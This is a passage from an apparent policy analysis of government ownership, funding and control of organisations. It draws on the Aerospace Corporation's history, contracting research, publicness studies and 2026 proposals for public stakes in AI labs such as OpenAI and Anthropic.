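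The book angered scientists. In *In The Name of Science*, a review for a Caltech magazine, Franklin called it a "violent, opinionated, reckless diatribe" whose charges were "seldom new, but all sensational". Franklin taught at Caltech, which ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, so he was hardly a detached reader. His complaint about tone may be fair, but the charges could be true without being new.

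### The Aerospace Corporation

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are privately operated bodies that work mainly for a federal sponsor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) counts more than 70 that had worked for the Defense Department. The number operating at once peaked at 43 in 1972 and had fallen to 10 by 1995. FFRDCs accept unusual restrictions in return for long-term work and access to sensitive information. They may not make a profit, compete for federal work, serve commercial clients or manufacture products.

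The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Air Force on missiles and space systems, is one of these centres. It replaced a for-profit contractor, so its history shows what changed when the government altered the legal form of a company it depended on.

In February 1954, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force it needed an unusually competent new group to direct the development of an intercontinental missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) reproduces the main documents on what followed. The Air Force opened a field office in California under a general, but neither its staff nor industry had the competence to manage the whole project. In September, it gave a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, responsibility for systems engineering, which meant making sure all the parts of the missile would work together.

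The Air Force kept military policy, contract administration and "broad management control", and gave Ramo-Wooldridge technical direction of the project. The company was barred from developing or producing the missile or any of its parts. Air Force officers reasoned that a company with no missile to sell would give more objective advice.

A second committee reported in 1960 that the arrangement had worked extremely well, citing the rapid development of the Thor and Atlas missiles. However, the company's Space Technology Laboratories (STL) had grown far beyond the original plan. The Air Force had encouraged this growth, or at least tolerated it, by giving STL tasks outside its main field. The committee feared that STL's position could restrict the competition of technical ideas. Some members came from firms such as Hughes Aircraft and Bendix, which had a commercial interest in limiting STL,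 but the committee also praised STL's work and recommended keeping its most important functions in a single organisation.

The committee wanted a civilian contractor that had a "privileged and continuing position" and did not compete with industry. Project RAND, the Air Force's long-range research programme, was a precedent. *High Tech Trailblazers*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the Air Force moved the project from Douglas Aircraft to a new nonprofit in 1948 because of concern about conflicts of interest. A 1959 House report had also recommended turning STL into a nonprofit.

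The Aerospace Corporation was established in June 1960. Simon Ramo, a founder of Ramo-Wooldridge, told the Los Angeles Times in *Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great* that he had originally suggested creating the corporation to avoid a conflict of interest. He also had a business reason, because the Pentagon had barred his firm from building hardware. By the end of the year, Aerospace had bought STL's newly finished research centre, according to Astronautics Now.

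| | Ramo-Wooldridge and STL, 1954–60 | Aerospace, from 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Private founders | The Air Force arranged it, after criticism of STL |
| Who owned it | Shareholders | Nobody holds shares, because it is a nonprofit |
| Who paid | The Air Force, for the missile work | Mainly the Air Force |
| Who decided | The Air Force set policy and managed contracts, and the company directed the engineering | The Air Force ran the programmes, and Aerospace supplied engineering and technical advice |
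| To whom it answered | The Air Force and its shareholders | The Air Force and its trustees |

The Aerospace Corporation's *Annual Progress Report* (1961) describes the company's first year of technical work under one Air Force contract. In 1994, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Defense Department supplied about 96% of Aerospace's funding ($363 million of $379 million). By then, Congress was capping the department's total spending at centres like Aerospace, and a Pentagon office divided that total among them. Congress could therefore limit Aerospace's size without examining its technical advice.

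Perry and Rainey's eight-cell table would put Aerospace in the same market-controlled cell as Grumman, although Aerospace had hardly any market to control it.

The change to a nonprofit removed the owners' interest in selling hardware, but it moved the experts to another private organisation, and the 1960 committee found that the Air Force still could not direct such projects without outside experts. However, the committee also found that the Air Force's own competence had grown substantially since 1954, despite six years of dependence on a contractor. The Air Force was also still able to replace that contractor.

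### Third-party government and the smart buyer

Lester Salamon, a scholar of public policy, extended the study of contracting to domestic programmes. In a 1981 article, *Rethinking Public Management*, he argued that researchers should study the tools government uses, such as contracts, grants and loan guarantees, as well as its agencies and programmes. He called governing through these tools "third-party government". In his account, third parties share discretion over how to spend public money and use public authority. For example, a bank exercises some of this discretion when it decides which applicants get a government-backed loan.

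Salamon also noticed that indirect tools are often easier to enact, because they bring in powerful allies and avoid enlarging the bureaucracy, but harder to manage. Legislators may therefore prefer the arrangements that government is least able to supervise.

Donald Kettl's *Government by Proxy* (1988) examined the management problem across contracts, grants, loans, tax breaks and regulation. Government and its proxies often want different things, and officials may depend on the proxies to find out what is happening. A contractor that falls behind schedule, for example, may be the only party able to explain the delay.

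In *Sharing Power* (1993), Kettl described the smart-buyer problem. A smart buyer knows what to buy, who to buy it from, and what it has bought. Kettl used five areas of government purchasing to test the common advice that government should rely on competition.

- **Routine services.** Federal agencies compared the cost of doing jobs such as maintenance themselves with bids from private firms. Many suppliers existed and officials could describe the job, so the conditions for competition were good. Agencies still resisted the comparisons, and claims of savings were difficult to check.
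- **Long-distance telephone service.** The government replaced its old network with a system called FTS 2000 and divided the work between AT&T and Sprint. Few companies could supply such a system, so government had to create competition by the way it bought.
- **Toxic waste.** The Environmental Protection Agency hired contractors for much of the Superfund programme, which cleans up contaminated sites. It had too few experts to supervise them, and some of the firms also worked for the companies responsible for the pollution.
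- **Nuclear weapons.** Private firms ran the Energy Department's weapons plants. Officials concentrated on production and knew too little about what happened inside the plants, which left serious contamination.
- **Social services.** State and local governments often found few organisations able to provide what they needed. They tended to renew contracts with familiar providers and had limited means of judging the results.

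Kettl's cases show that competition does not replace government expertise. A poorly informed official can compare prices when many firms sell a familiar service, but has to know much more when there are few sellers and the product is hard to judge. In those harder cases, government is also most likely to have hired a contractor because it lacked the expertise itself.

Poor supervision of contractors affects some agencies' main activities. Kelman's *Remaking Federal Procurement*, written almost a decade after *Sharing Power*, reports that contracts took 46% of the Defense Department's budget, 78% of NASA's and 94% of the Energy Department's. Kelman argues that such agencies should treat managing contracts as one of their core skills.

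H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan used the term "hollow state" for government's reliance on third parties to deliver public services. At the extreme, government only coordinates the organisations it pays. In 1995, Provan and Milward compared networks of mental health providers in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. Clients fared best in Providence, where one central agency coordinated the services and the state controlled funding fairly directly. Many links between providers did not guarantee good results.

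Four cities are too few to establish a general law, and Providence also had more money to spend. But the comparison shows that hollow arrangements can differ considerably in quality. A government that provides no services can still influence the result by choosing who coordinates the network and keeping its funding stable.

### How a buyer loses the ability to judge

Bell's panel, Nieburg and Kettl describe parts of a process by which government can lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

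Government by proxy begins when an agency receives a task that its staff cannot do, or when a personnel ceiling prevents it from hiring people to do the work. The agency then contracts with a firm that has the expertise. This is often sensible because contractors can start quickly and, at least in theory, the agency can let them go when the job ends.

The agency's own experts then have more reason to leave. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that people at federal research centres sometimes worked beside government employees on the same project for very different salaries. The gap was intentional, because higher pay allowed the centres to hire scientists whom government could not attract. But government scientists could also see what they could earn elsewhere. As the contractor takes over the interesting work, the experts who stay at the agency have fewer chances to learn.

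Eventually, the agency can no longer judge the work. Officials have to accept the contractor's account or hire another contractor to check it. Guttman found that contractors could be reviewing their own work without officials knowing.

At that point, the contractor can begin to shape the requirement. Officials ask it to help write the next plan, budget or specification because it knows best what is feasible. It can influence the result without acting dishonestly, since engineers naturally recommend the methods they know. The agency still approves each contract, but it chooses among options the contractor has defined.

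Senator David Pryor investigated the Energy Department's reliance on contractors. In 1980, the department had 20,000 federal employees and between 100,000 and 200,000 contract workers. His subcommittee found it hard to see "what, if anything, is left for officials to do". Around 1990, he found contractors were writing the Energy Secretary's testimony to Congress without the Secretary's knowledge. The department knew support contractors cost about $25,000 more per person each year than officials doing similar work, but caps on staff numbers left it no alternative.

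Pryor asked whether such practices broke the rule that only officials may do inherently governmental work. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, answered that it depended on the substance of the work, meaning how much discretion and value judgement went into making a decision for government. Reading the testimony aloud did not make it the Secretary's own work.

The Energy Department fits only part of this process. It inherited its system of contractor-run plants from the wartime atomic bomb project. Guttman quotes a director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, who explained that government had used contractors because it could not recruit the necessary talent as civil servants. The loss of the department's own experts therefore cannot fully explain its weakness, because many of the experts it relied on had never worked for government.

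Government can also interrupt the process. In 1980, two Navy centres in California began testing broader pay bands and performance-based pay. Coffey and his co-authors report that evaluations were favourable, and that laboratories which later adopted similar systems said they could recruit and keep better staff. The Navy centres helped to evaluate their own experiment, so the results should be treated with some caution, but they still support Bell's view that pay and working conditions affect whether government keeps its experts.

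In-house experts are of little use if nobody consults them. In the 1990s, the contractors building the Seawolf submarine chose a titanium alloy for its torpedo-tube doors that could crack in seawater. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory had measured this danger decades earlier, but the Navy's programme office approved the choice without asking them. The Navy discovered the mistake by chance, when another part of the same alloy broke during construction.

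### The case for independent contractors

Evidence also supports Price's defence of contracting. In the 1950s, studies by some federal research centres challenged established military policy. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that outsiders may be more willing to do this partly because a government employee or officer could find it difficult to criticise equipment designed at the request of their own boss. Moving all the experts into government might give officials more control over them but worse advice.

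This evidence covers only a small part of the system, since people doing such long-range studies never made up more than 1% of the centres' staff. Building a missile or running a weapons plant rarely leads to public disagreement about policy.

A contractor's independence also depends on who else it can work for. A university with students, donors and several federal sponsors can survive a dispute with one of them. Aerospace received almost all its money from the Defense Department, and its status kept it from seeking commercial clients. This restriction protected its advice from commercial interests but made it more dependent on its sponsor. Sponsors and centres clashed because the centres wanted research freedom and the sponsors wanted results they could use immediately.

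Price's argument is also weaker when government relies on one contractor. In 1961, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* reported that more than 350 nonprofit organisations had been formed since the war, most working on missile, electronic or atomic technology. Government therefore had many possible advisers, but it might still have only one on a particular project. STL was in that position on the missile programme, and the 1960 committee worried that this would exclude ideas from elsewhere.

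Guttman identifies a conflict between independence and accountability. Contractors generally escape the freedom of information, ethics and pay rules that apply to officials. Extending those rules to contractors would make them more accountable, but could remove the flexibility that government hired them for. Leaving the rules as they are relies on officials to supervise contractors, and he doubts that they still can. He proposes a public service ethics for contractors, beginning with disclosure of their interests, because strictly enforcing the existing rules could deprive government of the workforce it needs.

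Price's pluralism is compatible with Bell's demand for competent officials. A variety of contractors can give government competing advice, but someone still has to choose between them. If officials cannot, the contractor with the best political connections may win, which is much closer to what Nieburg feared.

### What case studies can establish

A case study can show how control passed from one party to another. The Air Force documents record who proposed Ramo-Wooldridge, which decisions the Air Force kept, and why it later wanted a different organisation. Most of this would be absent from a spreadsheet of contract payments, which would show the Air Force paying a company throughout.

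Even accurate case studies cannot show how often government loses control, because investigators usually choose programmes that are already in trouble, as Pryor did when he returned to the Energy Department. A laboratory whose officials supervised a contractor competently for 20 years is less likely to attract a Senate inquiry.

Basic figures on the number of contract workers are uncertain. A 1999 Brookings Institution study estimated that about a million people worked for the Army under contract, while the Army's own later estimates were nearer 200,000. Researchers have also neglected contracting. In EconLit, a database of economics literature, Knott found ten times as many publications on federal research grants to universities as on research contracts with firms.

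Statistical work can fill some of the gaps. Brunjes (2016) used federal records of complex contracts and measured performance by how the contracts ended. Competitively awarded contracts were more likely to end early, and those held by experienced contractors were much less likely to. Experienced firms may perform better, but an agency might also keep a poor contractor because it has no replacement. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from how a contract ended, so they would still need to examine individual agencies.

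Research and development contracts, the type in most of the classic cases, have also become less common. Belenzon reports that they fell from 25% of all federal contracts in 1998 to 7% in 2015, while commercial contracts rose from 6% to 14%. Knott reports that firms' share of federal research and development money had fallen to 22.1% by 2018. Companies that sell the same product to government and to other customers depend on government less than Aerospace did, though officials can at least ask those other customers how well the product works.

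## What surveys and statistical studies of publicness have found

Surveys and statistical studies compare many organisations, so unlike case studies they can test whether companies generally behave differently as government influence over them grows. Researchers score each organisation for publicness and check whether the scores predict features such as what it produces, how many rules it works under or how well it performs. Some of the most relevant evidence concerns research laboratories, which are more like AI labs than the hospitals and universities in much of the other work.

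### Research and development laboratories

In *The 'Publicness Puzzle' in Organization Theory*, Bozeman and Bretschneider (1994) tested the core and dimensional approaches against each other on a sample of research and development (R&D) laboratories. They used legal status as the core measure and several numerical scales as the dimensional measures, which Welch (2014) describes in *Public Finance and Outcomes in Higher Education*.

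| Type of publicness | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Resources | The share of the budget from government contracts and grants, the share from appropriations, and the value of equipment and facilities that government financed directly |
| Goals and agenda | Answers to questions about how far government financing affected the laboratory's ability to continue its work and the course of its agenda |
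| Communications | Time on the telephone with government personnel, and correspondence from them |

The outcomes were each laboratory's output mix, bureaucratisation, red tape and external focus. Ownership and the dimensional scales each made a significant independent contribution to explaining them. Two privately owned laboratories tended to differ if government was heavily involved in only one of them, as did laboratories with similar government involvement but different legal status. This supports the dimensional approach, but it also means that ownership cannot be dropped from the classification.

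The scales have weaknesses when applied to AI labs. The resource scale includes equipment, so it could count government-financed computers even if a lab received no cash. But the questions about goals cover only the influence of government financing, so a lab that took no public money but needed official permission to continue a project could score low on them. The communications scale measures contact, so an hour spent lobbying an official could count the same as an hour spent taking instructions from one.

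Other studies of laboratories have similar findings. Anderson (2013), in *The End of Publicness?*, reports that Emmert and Crow's 1988 study covered 250 laboratories, many with ambiguous ownership. The variables that explained most were government influence on a laboratory's goals and the way it obtained its resources. Bozeman and Crow (1990), in *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories*, grouped 966 laboratories by their mix of political and market influence. The ordinary division into sectors accounted well for red tape, but the mix of influences was more informative about scientific and technical output and cooperative research. If the same holds for AI labs, government influence might change what a private lab works on, and with whom, before the lab becomes noticeably bureaucratic.

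Bozeman, Reed and Scott (1992) studied red tape in more than 900 research-intensive organisations. They restricted the study to research so that they would be less likely to mistake the effects of different kinds of work, such as policing and software development, for effects of publicness. Both government ownership and publicness were associated with more red tape, and publicness was a somewhat more robust predictor than ownership for some kinds of red tape. Contrary to earlier studies, an organisation's size made little difference.

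Barry Bozeman co-wrote most of these studies, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of studies by different researchers would. They mainly show that publicness is associated with differences in how laboratories work, which doesn't establish whether it makes them work better.

### Publicness and performance

The review by Andrews and colleagues examined effectiveness, efficiency and equity, meaning how fairly a service treats different groups. According to Anderson, they identified 129 articles and kept 31. They discarded theoretical papers, earlier reviews, and studies with no variation in publicness, no suitable measure of performance or no test of statistical significance. They also excluded studies of privatisation and contracting, which limits how far the review applies to AI labs with government contracts.

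The evidence on the three dimensions was very uneven:

- **Ownership** was the most studied. On balance, it had no significant relationship with efficiency or effectiveness. Public ownership went with more equity, but only three studies had examined this.
- **Funding** appeared in only a few studies. Public money may go with greater efficiency, but there was too little evidence for a firm conclusion.
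- **Political control** appeared in two studies, so the reviewers could draw only tentative conclusions about the dimension that matters most for a privately owned lab.

The effects of publicness were stronger in studies that had small samples, compared organisations at a single point in time, or included few controls for other organisational features. They weakened once researchers controlled for management, organisation and outside constraints. Andrews and colleagues concluded that publicness affects efficiency and equity, but that the size and direction of the effect vary with the design of the study. They had expected management and organisation to matter more than publicness.

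That conclusion needs some care, because controlling for management can hide a real effect of ownership. Suppose government ownership leads a hospital to adopt slow approval procedures, which make it less efficient. A researcher who compares only hospitals with equally slow procedures will find no effect of ownership, although ownership caused the procedures. Boyne's 2002 review of 34 studies, which Anderson summarises, makes this example plausible. It found support for only three supposed differences between public and private organisations, and one was that public organisations are more bureaucratic.

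Andrews and colleagues also suggested that political control might change the effects of ownership and funding. For example, heavy regulation of a private company's strategy and products could cancel out the effect of private ownership. Testing this requires data on all three dimensions together, but few of the studies they reviewed included more than one.

### Tests that separate funding from control

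Welch did include all three dimensions, in a study of American research universities. She wanted to know whether department heads had less authority over hiring where the university faced more political control. The data came from a survey of 770 heads of science, engineering and related departments at 154 universities. The heads reported which of 13 things they could offer a prospective faculty member without involving a dean, provost or president. Their answers were converted to a score from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.4.

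Welch measured funding by each university's income from state and local appropriations and from federal appropriations and government grants and contracts. She measured control by the state's power over tuition fees. A university scored 2 if it had the main say over its fees and controlled the revenue from them, 1 if it had only one of these powers, and 0 if it had neither.

Welch found no strong overall association between the heads' authority and either legal status or the measures of publicness, although income from government grants and contracts did have a statistically significant relationship with authority. Only about 18% of the variation in authority lay between universities. The rest was between heads at the same university, which no measure of a university's publicness could explain. The control measure also partly repeated the distinction between public and private ownership,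 because Welch gave every private university a score of 2.

Welch's criticism of other people's measures is more useful. She calls funding figures "at best proxies" for political authority, because they assume a government that pays more also controls more. A related study in the same dissertation gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In 2010, universities with less authority over tuition did rely somewhat more on public money, but the result depended on how Welch constructed her index, and she found no meaningful relationship when she compared the same universities across 2002, 2005 and 2010.

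The clearest case of control mattering more than funding comes from hospitals. Goldstein and Naor (2005), whose work Welch and Anderson both summarise, measured funding by the share of a hospital's revenue from Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes. They measured control by the hospital's public responsibilities and its compliance with outside requirements. Control had a significant effect on quality management throughout their models, and ownership was related to some practices, but funding was not. Anyone who had measured publicness only by public revenue would have concluded that it made no difference. In Heinrich and Fournier's study of substance abuse treatment, ownership and publicness explained little of the variation between programmes.

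### Federal contracts and R&D productivity

*The Impact of Federal R&D Contracts on Firms' R&D Productivity* (Knott, Josephson and Lee, 2025) provides evidence on contracting of the kind the 2011 review left out. It studied publicly traded American companies that did research and had at least one patent between 2001 and 2020, and compared those that had received a first federal research contract with those that had not yet received one or never did. It could not use companies that already had a contract in 2001, because the researchers could not see how those companies had behaved before it.

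They measured a company's productivity by adding up the changes in its stock-market value when its patent grants were announced during a year, then dividing the total by its research spending in the previous year, including federal money. Companies without federal contracts averaged 2.9, or $2.90 of market value for each dollar of research spending.

The basic model was

productivity = β × (after first contract) + company effect + year effect + error

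where "after first contract" is 1 from the year of a company's first federal research contract onwards, and 0 before it. The company effect removes permanent differences between firms, and the year effect removes changes that affected every firm. The estimate of β was 0.757, so productivity rose by about 76 cents per dollar of research, roughly a quarter of the average. With a standard error of 0.414, this falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

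A second method tracked companies by the number of years since their first contract. The effect began in the first year and rose to a peak of 5.4 in the fifteenth. That peak is based on limited data, because only companies that won their first contract by about 2005 could have reached their fifteenth year before the data ended. "Duration" here also includes years in which a company had no contract, so a firm with a single contract in 2003 would count as having 15 years of exposure in 2018. The result is therefore weaker evidence about prolonged dependence on government than it may seem.

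A larger federal share of research spending did not bring a larger benefit. The coefficient on that share was −0.520, with a standard error of 0.193, so a company whose federal share rose from zero to 10% would be expected to lose about 5 cents of market value per dollar of research. This result raises doubts about measuring publicness by revenue, because if money were a good guide to influence, and influence produced the benefit, the companies with the largest federal share should have gained most.

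Knott and colleagues tested whether the benefit came simply from expected future sales, since government often buys the products whose development it has funded. They used the Budget Control Act of 2011, which forced cuts in federal spending and made such sales less likely. The share of firms with federal research contracts fell by 45%, yet the average effect on productivity rose from 0.80 before 2011 to 2.11 afterwards. The researchers took this as evidence that expected sales did not explain the benefit. The test is not decisive, because the effect increased with time since a firm's first contract, and by the later period many firms had been contractors for longer, which could have raised the average despite the cuts.

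They also examined the research itself. After a first contract, companies' patents moved further from their previous technical fields, but the number of patents and the citations to them did not change significantly. A research manager who had also worked for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told them that government funds problems that have no adequate solution, and that the results often have commercial uses. They cite iRobot, which developed robots for bomb disposal and later used the technology in a vacuum cleaner. One interview is weak evidence for a general explanation, but the change in patents would be expected if a government customer influenced a company's choice of research.

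Earlier work on federal contracts gave conflicting results. Levy and Terleckyj (1983) estimated that each dollar of federal research contracted to industry led companies to spend another 27 cents of their own. Griliches (1986) found that federally funded research was much less productive than company-funded research. Knott and colleagues suggest that his data may come from a period when government was spending too much on industrial research.

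### Problems of measurement and selection

Many of these studies depend on managers' descriptions of their own organisations. *Red tape and technology transfer in US government laboratories* relied on the directors of 276 federal and state laboratories for data on both red tape and success in getting others to adopt their technology. A frustrated director may rate both poorly, which would create a correlation even if red tape had no effect. The study also used some objective measures of red tape, which reduces this problem.

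The wording of a question can also affect whether the public and private sectors appear to differ. Rainey and Bozeman (2000) report that public and private managers answer similarly when asked how formal their organisations are, but very differently when asked about constraints under personnel and purchasing rules. A general question about bureaucracy would not reveal this difference. For an AI lab, asking a specific question, such as whether it may hire a particular foreign researcher, would probably be more informative than asking executives how much influence government has.

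Funding and control are difficult to separate when they occur together, as they did in the banks after the financial crisis. If *r* is the correlation between them in a sample, including both in a standard regression multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − *r*²). At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is more than five times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. A researcher could then easily find that neither had a significant effect, even if together they mattered a great deal. Organisations that government controls closely but hardly funds would help to separate the two, but the existing studies include few of them. An AI lab that needed official approval to release a model but earned nearly all its revenue from private customers would be one such organisation, so predictions about it would have to rely on organisations with a rather different combination of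 funding and control.

Companies also choose whether to seek government work, and agencies choose which companies to hire. Knott and colleagues' method controls for permanent differences between companies, and they found no significant difference in trends before the first contract. But the method cannot rule out the effect of another change at about the same time as the contract. For example, a company might appoint an excellent research director who both wins a federal contract and improves the rest of its research, and the estimated effect of the contract would then include that improvement.

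Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide what each participant sees. In *Resource Publicness Matters in Organizational Perceptions*, Xu and Li (2022) ran two online experiments in which people judged an imaginary care centre for the elderly. People rated the centre warmest and most competent when it was funded by donations, followed by government funding and then fees. Brewer and Brewer (2011), according to Anderson, found that people worked faster and more accurately when they believed a government agency was funding the work. These studies are good tests of how a label affects people's impressions and effort, but Brewer and Brewer's participants were college students, and neither study shows how a company responds when an agency can end its contract or veto a sale.

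AI companies differ greatly in size from most of the organisations in these samples. The federal contractors in Knott and colleagues' 2010 figures had average revenue of $4.7 billion and spent an average of $161 million on research. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone commits it to spending an average of at least $11 billion a year. Knott's full sample includes a few companies with research budgets about that large, and Bozeman, Reed and Scott found that size mattered little for red tape. But a large company with many investors and customers may be better able to refuse government's terms than a laboratory that depends on a few grants. Knott and colleagues' measure of productivity also requires traded shares, so nobody could calculate it for Anthropic before a stock market listing.

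### Anderson's case for ending publicness research

In 1953, the political scientist Wallace Sayre said that public and private organisations were alike in all *unimportant* respects. Anderson reviewed the research on health care and concluded that Sayre was wrong and that they were alike in all the important respects. He found no significant effect of publicness on performance, so he wants researchers to study management instead.

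Perotin and colleagues (2013) studied patients in England who received care funded by the National Health Service in public and private hospitals. The two groups reported different experiences of particular aspects of care, but ownership made no difference to average quality once the researchers accounted for differences between patients and between individual hospitals. Eggleston and colleagues (2008) reviewed 31 American studies and found that the apparent effect of hospital ownership depended on the data, period and region studied.

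Other evidence in the same article fits Anderson's conclusion badly. Rosenau and Linder (2003) reviewed 179 assessments of American health providers. Nonprofits did better in 59% of them, for-profit providers did better in 12%, and 29% showed mixed results or no difference. Another study found that public and nonprofit nursing homes performed equally well, and significantly better than for-profit ones. Anderson could fairly reply that these differences are between profit-making and other providers, and that government matters less than the profit motive. Even so, performance differed greatly between organisations with different owners.

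Andrews and colleagues, whose review Anderson relies on, thought it impossible to say with confidence whether publicness helps or harms performance. Anderson turns this into a "resounding no", but a lack of reliable evidence is a poor reason for such certainty, especially on political control, where the review included only two studies.

Anderson's practical objection is harder to answer. A convincing study would need a very large sample and measurements of ownership, funding, control, management and outside conditions over several years. Anderson doubts that anyone would pay for it, or that the findings would justify the cost. Rainey accepts that such studies are difficult and expensive, but thinks smaller ones should continue because many have produced meaningful results. Meier and O'Toole propose deriving specific predictions from a formal model of management and testing them, which would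 at least give researchers a reason for choosing one variable over another.

Moulton would judge organisations by public outcomes instead. She and Bozeman applied this approach to American mortgages in 2011 and found that borrowers were less likely to receive an expensive subprime loan where the lending environment was more public. However, their measure of publicness covered whole counties and combined factors such as regulated lenders, housing advice agencies and the sale of loans to government-sponsored enterprises. The study supports the idea that public influence can affect outcomes, but it cannot isolate the effect of political control over a single company.

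Anderson's criticism is weaker against using publicness to describe who can make a decision. A regulator can have the power to refuse a price increase whether or not that power makes the utility more efficient, and researchers can confirm this by reading the law and the regulator's decisions. His evidence is more of a problem for the claim that greater government influence would make an AI lab perform better, because existing studies give that claim little support.

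## Who owns, pays for and equips the labs: evidence from accounts and infrastructure

The US government has no reported shareholding in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so all three labs are private on the core approach. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump was still saying only "I might" to TIME about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and not the best authority, but it also relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration by July.

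A foreign state owns part of one of the labs. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was a lead investor when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which a software vendor compiled from filings and company statements. Nobody calls Anthropic a public body of Singapore as a result. People who classify companies by ownership evidently mean a controlling stake, so a small shareholding by the US government would not by itself make a lab public in their sense either.

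### Washington as a shareholder

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government shareholdings, counts 41 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired a stake or announced that it would. Fifteen of these deals had closed, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced. Some closed deals gave the government only a warrant, a right to buy shares later. Most of the companies had already worked with a federal agency under contracts, grants or loans that did not require them to give it shares.

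The standard examples in this literature can become outdated quickly. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the Commerce Department agreed in May 2026 to give $2.013 billion to nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, in exchange for shares. Perry and Rainey's table uses IBM as its example of a purely private enterprise. IBM probably still belongs there, since GlobalFoundries, another of the nine, was reportedly giving up only about 1% of its shares.

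### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI companies and could distribute its returns to American households. On 5 June, Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI companies. He spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", but gave no figure. Deutscher cites reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares.

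*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) summarises a July Financial Times report that Altman and his colleagues had suggested that the leading American AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a fund. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* adds that Altman had raised the plan with Trump, the commerce and treasury secretaries, and Senator Bernie Sanders. It was unclear whether any other company would agree.

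Sanders wanted much more, and in early June he proposed that the government take 50% of AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's response was surprisingly friendly. He said that on economics the two had "certain things that aren't that far apart".

At the $852 billion valuation that investors gave OpenAI in March, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion and a 50% stake $426 billion. The 5% stake comes to roughly $125 worth of shares for each person in the United States. If the shares paid a 1% annual dividend, each person would receive about $1.25 a year. A fast-growing company may pay no dividend, in which case the fund could raise cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

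The 5% and 50% plans would also give the government different amounts of control. A 5% holding would make it a minor investor. A 50% holding, if the shares carried votes, would let it block any decision that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need at least one more vote to pass one.

Neither plan has a clear legal route. The Financial Times' sources thought a deal might need an act of Congress, and Stan (2026) states in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism exists. Intel and the quantum companies gave shares in return for public money, but no lab has reported a grant large enough to exchange for shares. Voluntary donations by companies would avoid part of the difficulty, but taking half of a company from unwilling shareholders without paying them would almost certainly bring a constitutional challenge. The Senate's defence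 bill for 2027 does not provide a route either, because the new authority to buy shares that Cato describes covers suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

### What Intel's shares give the government

A share usually gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings, including on who joins the board. The US government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel gave it the claim on profits but little independent voting power. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the common stock and received no board seat. Under the terms Intel announced, it also gained no special right to information and agreed to vote with the board on almost everything.

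The government's remaining interest in Intel is mostly financial. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government's return depended on the share price. The government also received a warrant for another 5% of the company, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant gives Intel a reason to keep its factories and is the only term in the deal that clearly concerns strategy.

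Dijkstra and Van der Meer's point that a minority shareholder can control a company when the other holdings are scattered does not apply here, because the government promised not to use its votes that way. The formal terms may still understate the government's influence. Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no Intel shares, so any power behind that demand did not come from ownership.

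### Votes and profits at Anthropic

A stake in Anthropic could give the government even less control than its stake in Intel does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five main classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
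| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon owns close to 11% of Anthropic, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Both hold non-voting shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns 1.3%, but he and his six co-founders control the class F vote. He therefore has more control over the company than either Amazon or Alphabet.

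If the federal government received 5% of Anthropic as class N stock, its stake would be worth about $75 billion at the November share sale's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, but it would have practically no votes. Class A stock would bring some votes, but even an owner of every class A share would have at most 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. Sanders's proposed 50% stake would therefore leave the founders in charge unless the law that created it also rewrote the company's charter, which Congress could attempt.

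### One government as owner, customer and regulator

Even non-voting shares could change how the government behaves. Cato quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asking who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this problem, because the government would hold the same percentage of each leading lab. The government would still have a financial reason to prefer those labs to a newcomer in which it owned nothing.

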